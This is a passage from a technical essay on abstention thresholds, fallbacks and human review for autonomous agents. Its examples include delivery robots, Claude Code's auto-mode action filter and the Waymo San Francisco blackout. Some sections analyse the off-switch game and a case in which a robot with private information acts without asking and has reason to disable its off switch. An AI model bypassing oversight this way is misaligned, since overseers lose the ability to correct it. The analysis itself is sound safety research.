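How much coverage the system can keep depends on how well it ranks cases, and a guarantee doesn't improve that ranking. *Know When to Abstain* (Heng and Soh, 2025) derives better rankings from the Neyman–Pearson lemma, with the two hypotheses being that the classifier is right and that it is wrong. The best score is therefore the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the input is among cases the classifier gets right than among those it gets wrong. Calibrated confidence already ranks cases in this order, so the new scores are for classifiers whose confidence is not calibrated.

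Heng and Soh approximate the ratio by first splitting the training examples into those the classifier labelled correctly and those it got wrong. A new input scores well if it lies near the first group and far from the second in the network's internal representation. One version measures distance to the average of each class, and the other measures distance to the nearest examples. They also add these scores to an existing score, the margin between the classifier's two highest raw outputs.

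They tested the scores on ImageNet and six variants of it, including sketches, artistic renditions, blurred or noisy pictures and objects photographed from unusual angles. Each shifted test mixed one variant with ordinary ImageNet images. The classifiers were CLIP, which matches images to text descriptions; EVA, a large network trained on labelled images; and the older ResNet-50. They also ran a language test on Amazon reviews. The seven baselines included confidence, the margin and ordinary distance to the training data. The table gives the average area under the risk–coverage curve, in per cent, where lower is better.

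| Score | CLIP | EVA | ResNet-50 | Shifted reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence | 8.4 | 5.4 | 16.5 | 13.9 |
| Margin | 5.7 | 4.1 | 16.2 | 14.1 |
| Best new combination | 5.0 | 3.9 | 15.8 | 13.6 |

The new combinations did best in every column, but most of the gain over confidence for CLIP and EVA came from the margin, which others had already proposed. Without the margin, the new distance scores did much worse than confidence on ResNet-50, at 21.1 and 25.3. The best combination also varied between models, so an engineer would need labelled data to choose one. The method itself needs few labels. With about one labelled image per class, the CLIP combination matched the margin on ordinary ImageNet, and it improved with more labels.

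Errors rose when the images changed, despite the better ranking. With CLIP's best combination, the area under the curve went from 4.0 on ordinary ImageNet to 11.3 when the test included heavily corrupted images. In theory, the two groups are all the cases the classifier will get right and all those it will get wrong, including shifted ones. But the scores estimate these groups from the original training images, so they can detect a new error only if it resembles an old one. Heng and Soh also tested images from classes absent from ImageNet, where every answer is wrong, and their scores again beat the baselines. But an engineer can't use the area under a curve to decide where to put the threshold after such a change.

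### When future cases differ from the calibration set

All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the calibration cases. A novel state breaks this assumption by definition. Suppose 1% of an agent's answers are wrong on familiar cases, and then 5% of the cases it meets come from outside the known classes, where any answer it gives is wrong. If it accepts these cases as often as familiar ones, about 6% of its answers will be wrong, but the certified bound will not change.

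Rare novel states are a problem even when the calibration set comes from the right environment. At the running example's base rate of one in a thousand, a sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no novel state. If the agent acted in every novel state, its error rate would rise by only 0.1 percentage points, although each of those errors costs 500. A guarantee that counts all errors equally can therefore hold without accounting for most of the harm.

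Tests on shifted data show error guarantees failing in two ways. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) tested language models that make decisions in nine shifted environments. With a 10% error target and thresholds certified on familiar data, the smaller of two models exceeded the target in 4 of 27 tests and the larger in 6. The excess is modest, because the method allowed a 10% chance of failure, or about 3 tests in 27. With a 5% target, the method could not certify any threshold in most runs, and the models answered almost none of the shifted cases.

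The other failure is in the confidence score itself. On satellite-image models, *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that refusing the least confident 10% of cases improved accuracy on clean data, but the benefit fell to zero as the images degraded. For the most overconfident models, refusing those cases made accuracy worse. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) found that risk–coverage performance moved further from the ideal as distribution shifts grew stronger. *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) found that removing two thirds of the frames from videos changed the confidence of Google's Gemini only modestly.

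An engineer can correct for some shifts by giving more weight to the calibration cases that are common in the new environment. Bai and Jin prove that their guarantee holds if the weights are known and the relationship between inputs and outcomes stays the same. In a test on 906 drug candidates with a changed mix of molecular weights, the method kept average losses within the limit even when the calibration weights were estimated. But reweighting can't show what happens in situations missing from the calibration set, such as lava when the calibration cases only include pavement.

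*Available Guardrails* (2026) measured how much such repairs reduce coverage on requests to a virtual assistant. When 30% of requests were outside the assistant's scope, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell to 75%. Exact reweighting restored it to 93.5%, but coverage fell to 45.5%. When the correct answers changed but the requests looked the same, reweighting had no difference in the requests to correct for. After a 5% change of this kind, recalibrating with new labels restored accuracy but roughly halved coverage. After a 10% change, the recalibrated system refused every request. Monitoring was also slow, detecting a 2.5% change within 2,000 checks only 11.3% of the time.

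Refusal makes some guarantees possible even when the environment changes arbitrarily. *Learning When to Stop* (2026), which studies agents that imitate an expert and can hand control back, builds on a 2020 framework called PQ learning. In PQ learning, the learner receives labelled familiar cases and unlabelled cases from the new environment, and it may refuse to label those it can't label reliably. The new cases must be collected before the agent acts, so a robot encountering its first glass bus shelter would not have them.

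When an agent meets a new kind of input, it needs a check that doesn't rely on the classifier's confidence. Hendrickx and colleagues describe a separate rejector that examines each input before the classifier does and passes on only those that resemble the training data. It works with any classifier, but because it doesn't use the classifier's output, it can't detect ambiguous cases, which still need a confidence threshold. The designer can set the novelty threshold based on costs or a limit on false alarms, but certifying the error rate in novel states would require a labelled sample of those states.

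## How the cost of the fallback sets the tolerable false-alarm rate

A delivery robot in doubt might slow down, stop on the pavement, or stop halfway across a junction and hold up the traffic. Suppose these responses cost 0.1, 1 and 10. The base rate is still one in a thousand and a miss still costs 500, so the least-cost rule gives each response its own threshold:

| Fallback | Cost c | Threshold | Best false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost per decision |
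|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 0.1 | 0.19 | 42% | 96% | 0.060 |
| Stop | 1 | 1.35 | 8.9% | 74% | 0.218 |
| Block a junction | 10 | 2.51 | 0.6% | 31% | 0.411 |

Whether a false-alarm rate is tolerable depends on what the robot does when the alarm goes off. A rate of 9% would be much too low if the robot slows down and about fifteen times too high if it blocks a junction.

Less disruptive fallbacks also make the robot safer. With the same detector, it misses about 36 of 1,000 novel states if it can slow down, 257 if it has to stop and 694 if it has to block a junction. These figures assume that each response prevents all the harm, which is least plausible for slowing down.

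### A cheaper fallback or a better detector

The designer could instead improve the detector, so that the mean scores of familiar and novel states are more than two standard deviations apart.

| Separation of means | Cost c | False-alarm rate | Detection rate | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 8.9% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 6.3% | 83% | 0.147 |
| 3 | 1 | 4.2% | 90% | 0.094 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 15.9% | 84% | 0.159 |
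| 2 | 0.1 | 42% | 96% | 0.060 |

Increasing the separation to 2.5 raises the area under the ROC curve from 0.92 to 0.96 and cuts the total cost by a third. Halving the cost of the fallback cuts the total by almost as much. Replacing the stop with an equally effective slowdown cuts it by more than either change. A robot that still had to stop would need a separation of about 3.45, or an area of 0.99, to match that reduction. A large cut in the fallback's cost therefore helps more than a modest improvement in the detector, although a small cut may not.

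An experiment by Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle (2026), in *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy*, supports the same conclusion. A simulated robot had to go left, right or straight on through a narrow passage, and it either acted on its classifier's prediction or waited. As the threshold let it act more often, its collision rate rose from 7% to 35% and its average cost from 1.52 to 3.73. The method of computing uncertainty made almost no difference when the robot acted equally often under each method. When the researchers replaced waiting with driving straight on, costs and collisions rose substantially under every method.

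The uncertainty scores in that experiment ranked errors about equally well, so the experiment can't show how much a better detector would help. The simulation was also crude, since it converted seven human activities into three directions by an arbitrary rule.

### When the fallback may fail

With a fallback reliability q below 1, falling back costs c + p(1 − q)M in expectation, while acting still costs pM, where p is the probability of novelty. The agent should fall back when

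p > c/(qM).

The threshold depends only on c/q, so a fallback that works half the time needs the same threshold as a perfect one that costs twice as much. With c = 1:

| Reliability q | Best false-alarm rate | Detection rate | Harm prevented | Cost per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.9% | 74% | 74% | 0.218 |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 62% | 31% | 0.391 |
| 0.1 | 0.6% | 31% | 3% | 0.491 |

Under the rule, an agent should use an unreliable fallback less often than a reliable one, because each use prevents less harm at the same cost. At q = 0.1, following the rule reduces cost by less than 2% compared with never halting.

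The case for a low-cost fallback also depends on how reliably it prevents harm. If slowing down costs 0.1 but prevents only half the harm, its lowest cost per decision is 0.298, compared with 0.218 for a stop that always works. Slowing down would have to prevent about two thirds of the harm to match the stop.

### Several fallbacks, several thresholds

The robot doesn't have to choose one response for every alarm. Let the milder response have cost c₁ and reliability q₁, and the stronger one c₂ and q₂. The robot should begin the milder response when p exceeds c₁/(q₁M), and move to the stronger one when the extra harm prevented justifies the extra cost:

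p > (c₂ − c₁) / ((q₂ − q₁)M).

If slowing down prevents half the harm and stopping prevents all of it, the two thresholds are 0.04% and 0.36%:

| Response | Novelty score | Share of familiar states | Share of novel states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry on | below 0.54 | 70.6% | 7.2% |
| Slow down | 0.54 to 1.64 | 24.4% | 28.8% |
| Stop | above 1.64 | 5.0% | 64.0% |

With both responses available, the average cost is 0.183 per decision, lower than with either alone. The robot now stops in 5.0% of familiar states instead of 8.9%, because it slows down in milder cases. Slowing down is useful only if it prevents more harm per unit of cost than stopping does. If it prevented less than a tenth of the harm, stopping would be the better choice whenever the robot needed to intervene.

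Claude Code, a programming agent from the AI company Anthropic, has a graded system of this kind. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a fast filter that examines potentially risky actions and leans towards blocking them. If the filter flags an action, a model reasons about it before deciding whether to block it. After a block, the agent looks for a safer approach, and the system brings in a person after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

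The false-alarm rate falls as the response to a flag becomes more disruptive. The filter flagged 8.5% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real actions, which only led to some extra computation. The full system blocked 0.4%, and each block forced the agent to retry. However, adding the second check raised the miss rate from 6.6% for the filter alone to 17% for the full system on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Anthropic calls the full system an improvement for users who had switched all checks off, but arguably a step back for those who review every action carefully.

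### Reviewers who make mistakes

A human reviewer can do damage by overruling an agent that was right. So far, we have considered only fallbacks that fail by leaving the harm in place.

Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift*, include this possibility. Their classifier predicts whether the Columbia River at The Dalles, in the north-western United States, will be warm enough on a given day to harm salmon. In their main scenario, missing a warm day costs 100, a false warning costs 3 and a review costs 1. Let p be the probability of a warm day and a the reviewer's accuracy. A review then has an expected cost of

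1 + (1 − a)(100p + 3(1 − p)).

The system should ask when this is less than the expected cost of relying on the classifier.

Suppose the classifier predicts a safe day but gives a 5% chance of a warm one. Relying on that prediction has an expected cost of 5, while asking a reviewer who is right 90% of the time has an expected cost of about 1.8, so the system should ask. If the classifier instead predicts a warm day with 60% probability, issuing the warning has an expected cost of 1.2, while asking the same reviewer raises it to about 7.1, mostly because the reviewer might cancel a correct warning. If the classifier's probabilities are accurate, asking about a predicted warm day lowers the expected cost only if the reviewer is right more than 99% of the time.

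The researchers simulated reviewers of different accuracy on 1,208 days. Without review, the classifier was right on 92.7% of days. A review policy designed for perfect reviewers lowered accuracy to 91.3% with reviewers who were 90% accurate, and raised it to 93.6% with reviewers who were 95% accurate. Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer is right more often than the classifier on the referred days, where the classifier was already right 93.05% of the time. That figure is high because the policy refers even a predicted safe day whenever the risk of a miss exceeds about 1%.

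Accuracy is a poor guide to cost here. With reviewers who were 70% accurate, the same policy cost 1.99 a day. Adjusting the policy for their accuracy lowered the cost to 1.56 and the share of days under review from 44% to 37%. The final decisions were right on only 84% of days, but they cost less than the unreviewed classifier's (about 2.6) because reviewers caught some of the expensive misses. A fully automatic system with a lower probability threshold for warnings cost less still, at 0.60 a day. An agent with a poor reviewer may do better to choose a more cautious action itself than to ask for review.

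Yu and colleagues also moved the classifier to ten other river stations, where it was wrong on 34% to 83% of days. A novelty check flagged all days at all ten stations, so the system sent everything to review. With a perfect reviewer, this cost 1 a day and was the lowest-cost policy at eight stations. They also give an upper limit on the cost with imperfect reviewers, which is 11 a day at 90% accuracy. Their simulated reviewers make mistakes equally often on easy and hard cases, but real reviewers probably make more on the hard ones, which an agent is most likely to refer.

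### How people respond to alarms that are usually false

A reviewer's reliability may also depend on how many of the alarms are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were true. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of true alarms. The others tended to respond to all the alarms or to none.

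Suppose the robot's remote operator behaves like most of these students and responds to a share g of all alarms when a share g is genuine. The average alarm then prevents g² × M of harm. Each alarm still loses 1, because the robot waits even when the operator ignores it. Alarms are therefore worthwhile only if g² × 500 is more than 1, which means at least one in 22 has to be genuine.

At the threshold of 1.35, which was best for a reliable fallback, only one alarm in 121 is genuine. With this operator, that threshold gives an average cost of 0.587 per decision, more than the 0.5 from never halting. The best threshold for this operator is about 3.25, which has a false-alarm rate of 0.06% and lowers the cost only to 0.493. Axelsson's demand for extremely rare false alarms makes sense for an operator like this. However, the calculation extrapolates the students' behaviour to a share of true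 alarms well below the 25% at which Bliss and colleagues tested it.

Most permission prompts from programming agents concern harmless commands, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one prompt in each session with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

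If these refusal rates were values of q in the running example, the fall from 17% to 5% would lower the best false-alarm rate from 1.3% to 0.2%. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Neither point easily explains the decline within a session, though testers who reached 50 prompts may have differed from the rest.

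Hospitals have a similar problem. The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, describes a study in which Christopher Bonafide and colleagues used 210 hours of video to examine about 5,000 alarms. Only 13% of alarms in a children's intensive care unit needed action, and only 1% on an ordinary children's ward. Nurses who had recently had more of the alarms that needed no action took longer to reach the bedside. This is a correlation, and a busy shift could cause both.

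*False Alarm Effects in Early Warnings for Emergency Vehicles* found experimentally that drivers who had received only true warnings moved over faster than those who had received false ones, but it found no difference between drivers who had one false alarm and those who had two. The first false alarm may cause most of the delay, although comparing one with two gives little evidence about the effect of a hundred.

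The strongest evidence against the effect comes from air traffic control. In *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) examined radar tracks around 497 warnings that two aircraft might come too close, 47% of which were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts did not miss true alerts or respond late to them more often, and controllers often acted before the alert sounded.

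Those controllers were already watching the traffic, so they could judge an alert against what they knew. About half of their alerts were true, a far higher share than in the running example. Results from driving studies also conflict. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* cites simulator experiments in which frequent false alarms reduced compliance and others in which they made little difference. In the paper's second experiment, participants ignored the warnings at both high and low reliability.

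False alarms probably do the most harm when the person has no other view of the situation, as when a remote operator answers a call from an unfamiliar street. A designer can measure this harm by inserting test alarms with known answers and recording how often operators respond correctly as false alarms increase.

### When stopping is not safe

A stopped delivery robot is usually harmless, but a car that stops in a motorway lane may cause a collision, and a drone can't simply stop flying. c should include the expected harm from the fallback, so the right threshold depends on where the vehicle is. A robot that would block a junction by stopping there should resolve any uncertainty at the kerb, where stopping does a tenth as much harm. The harm also increases when many vehicles stop together, as driverless taxis did during a blackout in San Francisco.

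In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that keeps a safe fallback available. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot plans several steps ahead, takes the first step and then plans again. Their robots use a neural network to interpret camera images, and the fallback has to work with only simpler sensors after that network fails.

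The method begins with a recovery set, a group of states in which the robot can remain safe without its camera. For a delivery drone, this might be every state in which it has landed in a field. A landing on a busy road would not count. At each step, the controller does the following:

1. It plans a normal route from the camera's estimate of the robot's position.
2. It plans a second route that reaches the recovery set without the camera, allowing for wind and for ordinary errors in the estimate.
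3. It requires both routes to begin with the same move, and makes that move.
4. If the monitor then raises an alarm, the robot follows the rest of the second route. Otherwise it plans again.

Because the two routes share their first move, the robot is already on the way to safety when the alarm comes.

In one simulation, a drone had to cross a road where it was not allowed to land. It slowed down before the road and crossed only once it had found a route to safe ground on the far side. A drone with a second controller, which looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, came down on the road. Keeping a fallback available therefore slows the first drone even before any alarm.

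The monitor has to raise the alarm no later than the first moment at which the camera's error exceeds what the controller can tolerate. To calibrate it, the researchers record runs in which this happens and note the novelty score at that moment in each run. In use, the monitor raises an alarm unless the current score is lower than nearly all the recorded ones. With n recorded failures, the probability of missing a failure is at most

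δ + 1/(n + 1),

where the designer chooses δ. A limit of 5% requires at least 20 recorded failures. The monitor thus caps misses instead of false alarms.

The main test used a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. Its network was trained on 40,000 images of clear mornings, but the test runs could include night, rain or snow. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers calibrated the monitor on 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. The false-alarm rate was the share of runs in which the aircraft braked although its camera never failed. It was close to zero even with misses limited to 5%. With a 10% limit, no aircraft left the runway, and more than 80% of those that braked would otherwise have failed.

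These results are much better than the running example would suggest, partly because heavy weather looks very different from a clear morning and the researchers knew which kinds of weather to include. Like other calibrated guarantees, this one weakens when failures in use differ from the recorded ones. The method has no way to resume normal operation after an alarm, so a false alarm ends normal operation for the rest of the trip.

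### What it is worth to ask

Stopping gives up whatever the action would have achieved, but asking a person may not. Suppose an action is worth +10 with probability 0.9 and −50 otherwise. Acting is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 on average, and stopping is worth 0. A person who knows which case it is would approve the good action and refuse the bad one, so asking is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average, minus its cost. The agent should ask if asking costs less than 5.

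This example follows the game that Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) used in *The Off-Switch Game* to study whether a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person's decision. Its goal is to do what the person wants, but it is unsure what that is. If asking has no cost and the person always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. The robot can then infer from a refusal that the action would have been harmful, so it has no reason to disable the switch.

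People also make mistakes. If the person in the example decides correctly with probability a in both cases, the expected value of asking is 9a − 5(1 − a) before subtracting the cost of asking.

| Person's accuracy | Value before the cost of asking | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 9.0 | 5.0 |
| 90% | 7.6 | 3.6 |
| 80% | 6.2 | 2.2 |
| 64% | 4.0 | 0 |

The kind of mistake the person makes also matters. If they approve every action, asking gains the agent nothing and the value stays at 4. If they refuse every bad action but also more than 56% of good ones, asking is worse than acting without asking, even if asking itself carries no penalty.

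Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula for a robot whose uncertainty about the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The gain from asking is

σ² × (responsiveness) − |μ| × (probability that the person overrides the robot),

where responsiveness is the average rate at which approval becomes more likely as the action becomes more valuable. The second term is the loss from overrides that have nothing to do with the action's value. A robot that is nearly certain has little to gain from a person who often errs. The paper's example is a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. Making the robot more uncertain than the evidence warrants would strengthen its reason to ask, but it would also make the robot less useful.

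The argument changes when the robot knows things that the person doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a robot may then have reason to disable its off switch even if the person is perfectly rational. Tong (2026), in *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry*, gives a numerical example. A warehouse robot's sensors detect that a shelf bracket is about to collapse, but its operator can't see this. Picking the item is worth 430 if the shelf is sound and −840 if it isn't, and the operator thinks there is a 30% chance of a fault. By the operator's estimate, picking it is worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so the operator would approve. The robot expects this approval, so it picks the item without asking, which avoids the question's cost of 100, and the shelf collapses.

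If the robot and the operator both understand that the robot asks only when it has found a fault, the question serves as a warning and the operator refuses. On these figures, the operator should refuse whenever the chance of a fault is above 34%, so the warning still works if nearly two thirds of the robot's questions are false alarms. If the share were any higher, the operator would be right to approve the action despite the question.

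## When many agents ask for help at once

The least-cost threshold uses a fixed cost of asking, which is reasonable for an agent with its own helper. But agents in a fleet share helpers, so one agent's request can delay another's. The cost of asking therefore depends on how many other agents are asking at the same time.

Suppose a company has 800 driverless cars and 40 remote operators, and each request takes an operator two minutes. If each car requests help once an hour, the 800 requests keep about 27 operators busy. As long as the cars send requests independently, only about one request in a hundred has to wait. If each car requests help three times an hour, the operators receive 2,400 requests but can answer only 1,200, so 1,200 go unanswered every hour.

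In practice the queue stops growing, because a car that has stopped to wait for an answer sends no further requests. If each car asks for help after 20 minutes of driving on average, the fleet settles with 400 cars driving and 400 stopped, and the average wait for an operator is 18 minutes. All 40 operators are constantly busy, and half the fleet may be blocking traffic.

A small change in the scores can make many cars ask for help at once if it affects every car. In the running example, a threshold of 1.35 flags 8.9% of familiar states. If smoke or a power cut raises all the scores by 0.7 standard deviations, the same threshold flags 26%. One car with that problem would hardly affect the operators. When requests are independent, the number of busy operators varies around 27 with a standard deviation of about five, so having 40 operators leaves a comfortable margin, but that margin gives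 little protection against an event that affects all the cars together.

Raising the threshold to about 1.8 would bring requests back down to 1,200 an hour. A designer who tested one car with one attentive operator would have had no reason to set it that high.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis there treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote operator to confirm that it is safe to go, and they wait for the reply.

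Waymo (2026) described the day in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses driverless taxi services. The city gave its own account in SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026). Together they give this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| Noon | The first signals go dark, and the cars cross without notable problems |
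| 2:20 PM | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo car |
| About 3 PM | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 PM | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal |
| 5:14 PM | An ambulance sets out, and a disabled Waymo car delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:32 PM | Fire crews set out for Grant Avenue, and a Waymo car blocks one of them |
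| About 5:55 PM | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 PM | Reports to the city reach their peak |

Between noon and 11 PM, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, about two per car. More than 96% of the stops ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo points out that dark signals did not cause all of these stops, since the total may include cars held up by congestion or other people's erratic driving.

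The 96% figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because cars that eventually drive on can still wait a long time. In the invented fleet above, every car would eventually drive on, but after an average wait of 18 minutes. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the disruption but declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA).

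Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if all 1,593 stops had happened at dark signals, that would be fewer than one stop for every four crossings, so the cars could usually handle a dark signal. The company blames a sudden spike in confirmation requests, which created a backlog. It says it wrote the confirmation rules out of caution during its early deployment, and that they had worked in smaller outages. Waymo had kept a threshold that suited a small fleet while the fleet grew.

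The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 PM and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A quarter of the reports mentioned several cars at once. In seven incidents, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport, and one transit vehicle was 41 minutes late. SFMTA considers these figures a large undercount because staff were too busy to write reports. It also concedes that it cannot use its records to fully separate the effects of the cars from the effects of the blackout.

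Waymo's telephone line for emergency services became overloaded as well. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher stayed on the line for 53 minutes. They were trying to get cars moved while handling about 40% more emergency calls than usual. The people who might have cleared the road were therefore waiting in a second queue, which had filled up for the same reason as the first.

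Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure. He thought the company could not help so many cars at once and should have suspended the service as soon as they began to have trouble. He asked what would have happened in an earthquake with thousands of these cars on the road.

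Waymo's account of the backlog largely supports Koopman's diagnosis. The company suspended the service about 55 minutes after the requests surged. Suspending it earlier would probably have helped, but it would not have cleared the streets immediately, because the cars still had to finish trips, park or cross dark signals on the way back. The city's reports peaked after the suspension. The backlog also can't explain the car at the substation, which was in the way more than two hours before the surge.

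### How context and surge alerts change the decision

Waymo has since made two changes that correspond to parts of the threshold calculation. One is a system for marking a region as blacked out, which changes the base rate the cars use.

For example, suppose one signal in 10,000 is dark on an ordinary day. The car's cameras recognise 99% of dark signals, but they also report one working signal in 10,000 as dark. When the cameras report a dark signal, the odds that it really is dark are about

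1/9,999 × 0.99/0.0001 ≈ 1,

so the report is as likely to be wrong as right, and the car has good reason to ask. In a blacked-out district where nine signals in ten are dark, the prior odds are 9 to 1, and the same report is wrong only about once in 90,000 times. The car can keep its threshold and cross without asking.

Knowing about the blackout resolves the doubt about the signal, but other drivers may still fail to stop. If crossing becomes more dangerous during a blackout, M rises, and a car should ask for help at a lower probability of trouble. Waymo expects the new system to reduce requests but has not published figures on whether the cars still cross as safely.

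The other change is an internal alert when requests about dark signals suddenly increase. Unlike a single request, many at once are strong evidence of a common cause. In the invented fleet, operators normally receive about 13 requests a minute, and chance alone would push the number above 30 about once a month. If every car asks three times as often, about 40 arrive in the first minute. An alert set at 30 would sound almost immediately, long before half the fleet had stopped. The alert doesn't answer any requests, but it gives managers time to mark the region, recall cars or bring in more operators.

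SFCTA also reports that Waymo has created a kind of triage for operational problems. At the March hearing, the company declined to give its ratio of remote operators to cars, although Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) had reported about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at a time for a fleet of 3,000. That is about 43 cars per assistant, compared with 20 in the invented fleet. If each request took two minutes, the 70 assistants could answer 0.7 requests per car per hour. A worldwide team can handle a surge in one city more easily than a local team with the same number of cars per assistant, but the surge then also delays cars elsewhere.

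Nobody outside the companies can calculate how much spare capacity this leaves. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that Senator Ed Markey questioned seven companies, including Waymo, Tesla and Zoox, and none disclosed how often its remote assistants step in.

### What regulators have done since

Days after the blackout, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told Insurance Journal (2025) that the federal government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) addressed part of the problem in rules it adopted on 28 April 2026 and summarised in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Companies must answer calls from emergency services within 30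 seconds. When local officials declare an emergency zone, companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. They must also report immobilised vehicles, and the DMV can limit the size of a fleet. The emergency provisions took effect on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

These rules address the hotline queue directly, but the 30-second limit does not apply to requests from the cars, so a company could meet it and still leave hundreds of cars waiting at junctions. The power to limit fleet size addresses the cause more closely, because the risk depends on the number of cars per operator.

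San Francisco asked CPUC to require emergency plans that grow with the fleet and joint exercises to test them. CPUC's *Track 1A Decision* (2026), a proposal dated 4 September, covers exemptions, permits, service areas, airports and purpose-built vehicles, but has no section on blackouts or emergency plans. The proceeding remains open. In August, the commission had already approved Waymo's plan to expand its service across the Bay Area and Los Angeles and into Sacramento and San Diego (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*).

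The DMV banned Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026, but for a different reason. Kelety (2026), in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*, reports that the department called the cars an "imminent hazard", and CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* links the ban to cars that drove through construction zones. The cars had stopped too readily during the blackout for the amount of help available, but in the construction zones they kept driving when they should have stopped or taken another route. A regulator that punished only stopped cars would encourage companies to raise their thresholds for stopping, which would lead to more incidents like those in the construction zones.

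### A price on each review

When there are too few operators, somebody has to decide which requests they answer. Suppose five cars ask for help at once. Each review costs 1 and prevents all the harm if the state is novel, so its expected saving is pM − 1.

| Car | Chance of novelty | Harm of a miss | Expected saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2,000 | 19 |
| B | 20% | 50 | 9 |
| C | 1% | 500 | 4 |
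| D | 30% | 10 | 2 |
| E | 0.1% | 500 | −0.5 |

If the operators have time for two reviews, they should take A and B. Car D has the highest chance of novelty but ranks fourth, because little can go wrong in its situation. Car E should not have asked for help, even if every operator was free.

Yu and colleagues prove the general rule that, with at most k reviews available, the lowest-cost policy reviews the k cases with the largest expected savings, leaving out any whose expected saving is negative. Each additional review saves no more than the one before. The proof assumes that reviewing one case doesn't change the cost of another, except by using up one of the k reviews.

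With two reviews available, a third would save 4, by covering car C. Economists call this the shadow price of a review, meaning the value of one more unit of a scarce resource. If the company charges each car a price λ for using an operator, in addition to the review cost c, a car should ask when

p > (c + λ)/M.

At any price between 4 and 9, A and B ask and the others don't. Each car can then decide without comparing its case with the others', as long as somebody sets the price correctly. When operators have time to spare, the price λ is zero and the rule becomes the ordinary least-cost threshold.

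In the running example, suppose operators can review one decision in a hundred. If one state in 10,000 is novel, this limit doesn't matter, because the least-cost rule sends fewer decisions than that for review. If one in 1,000 is novel, an extra review saves about 6, and if one in 100 is novel, it saves about 78. An operator's time is therefore worth far more during an unusual event than on an ordinary day. Neither a fixed threshold nor a budget that pays for just enough operators to handle average demand accounts for this change.

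The queueing penalty applies only to fallbacks that use an operator. A car that slows down or pulls over by itself doesn't add to the queue, so a busy fleet should rely more on these responses. The fleet also needs a safe default for requests that nobody answers. During the blackout, Waymo's default was to stay put, even at a junction.

A review budget also requires a score that ranks the cases, and a novelty alarm may not provide one. Yu and colleagues' novelty check flagged every day at ten new river stations, so it could not be used to choose which days to review first under a fixed quota. With reviewers who were 95% accurate and a quota of half the days, their method had an average cost of 1.77 a day, compared with 1.87 for no review. Another way of ranking the days lowered the average to 1.69 with a quota of only 30%. Even at the original station, no ranking was best at every quota.

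These quotas forced the system to use all its reviews, including those that cost more than they saved. A budget that allows unused reviews would do at least as well if the estimated savings were accurate.

### When agents can look for the answer themselves

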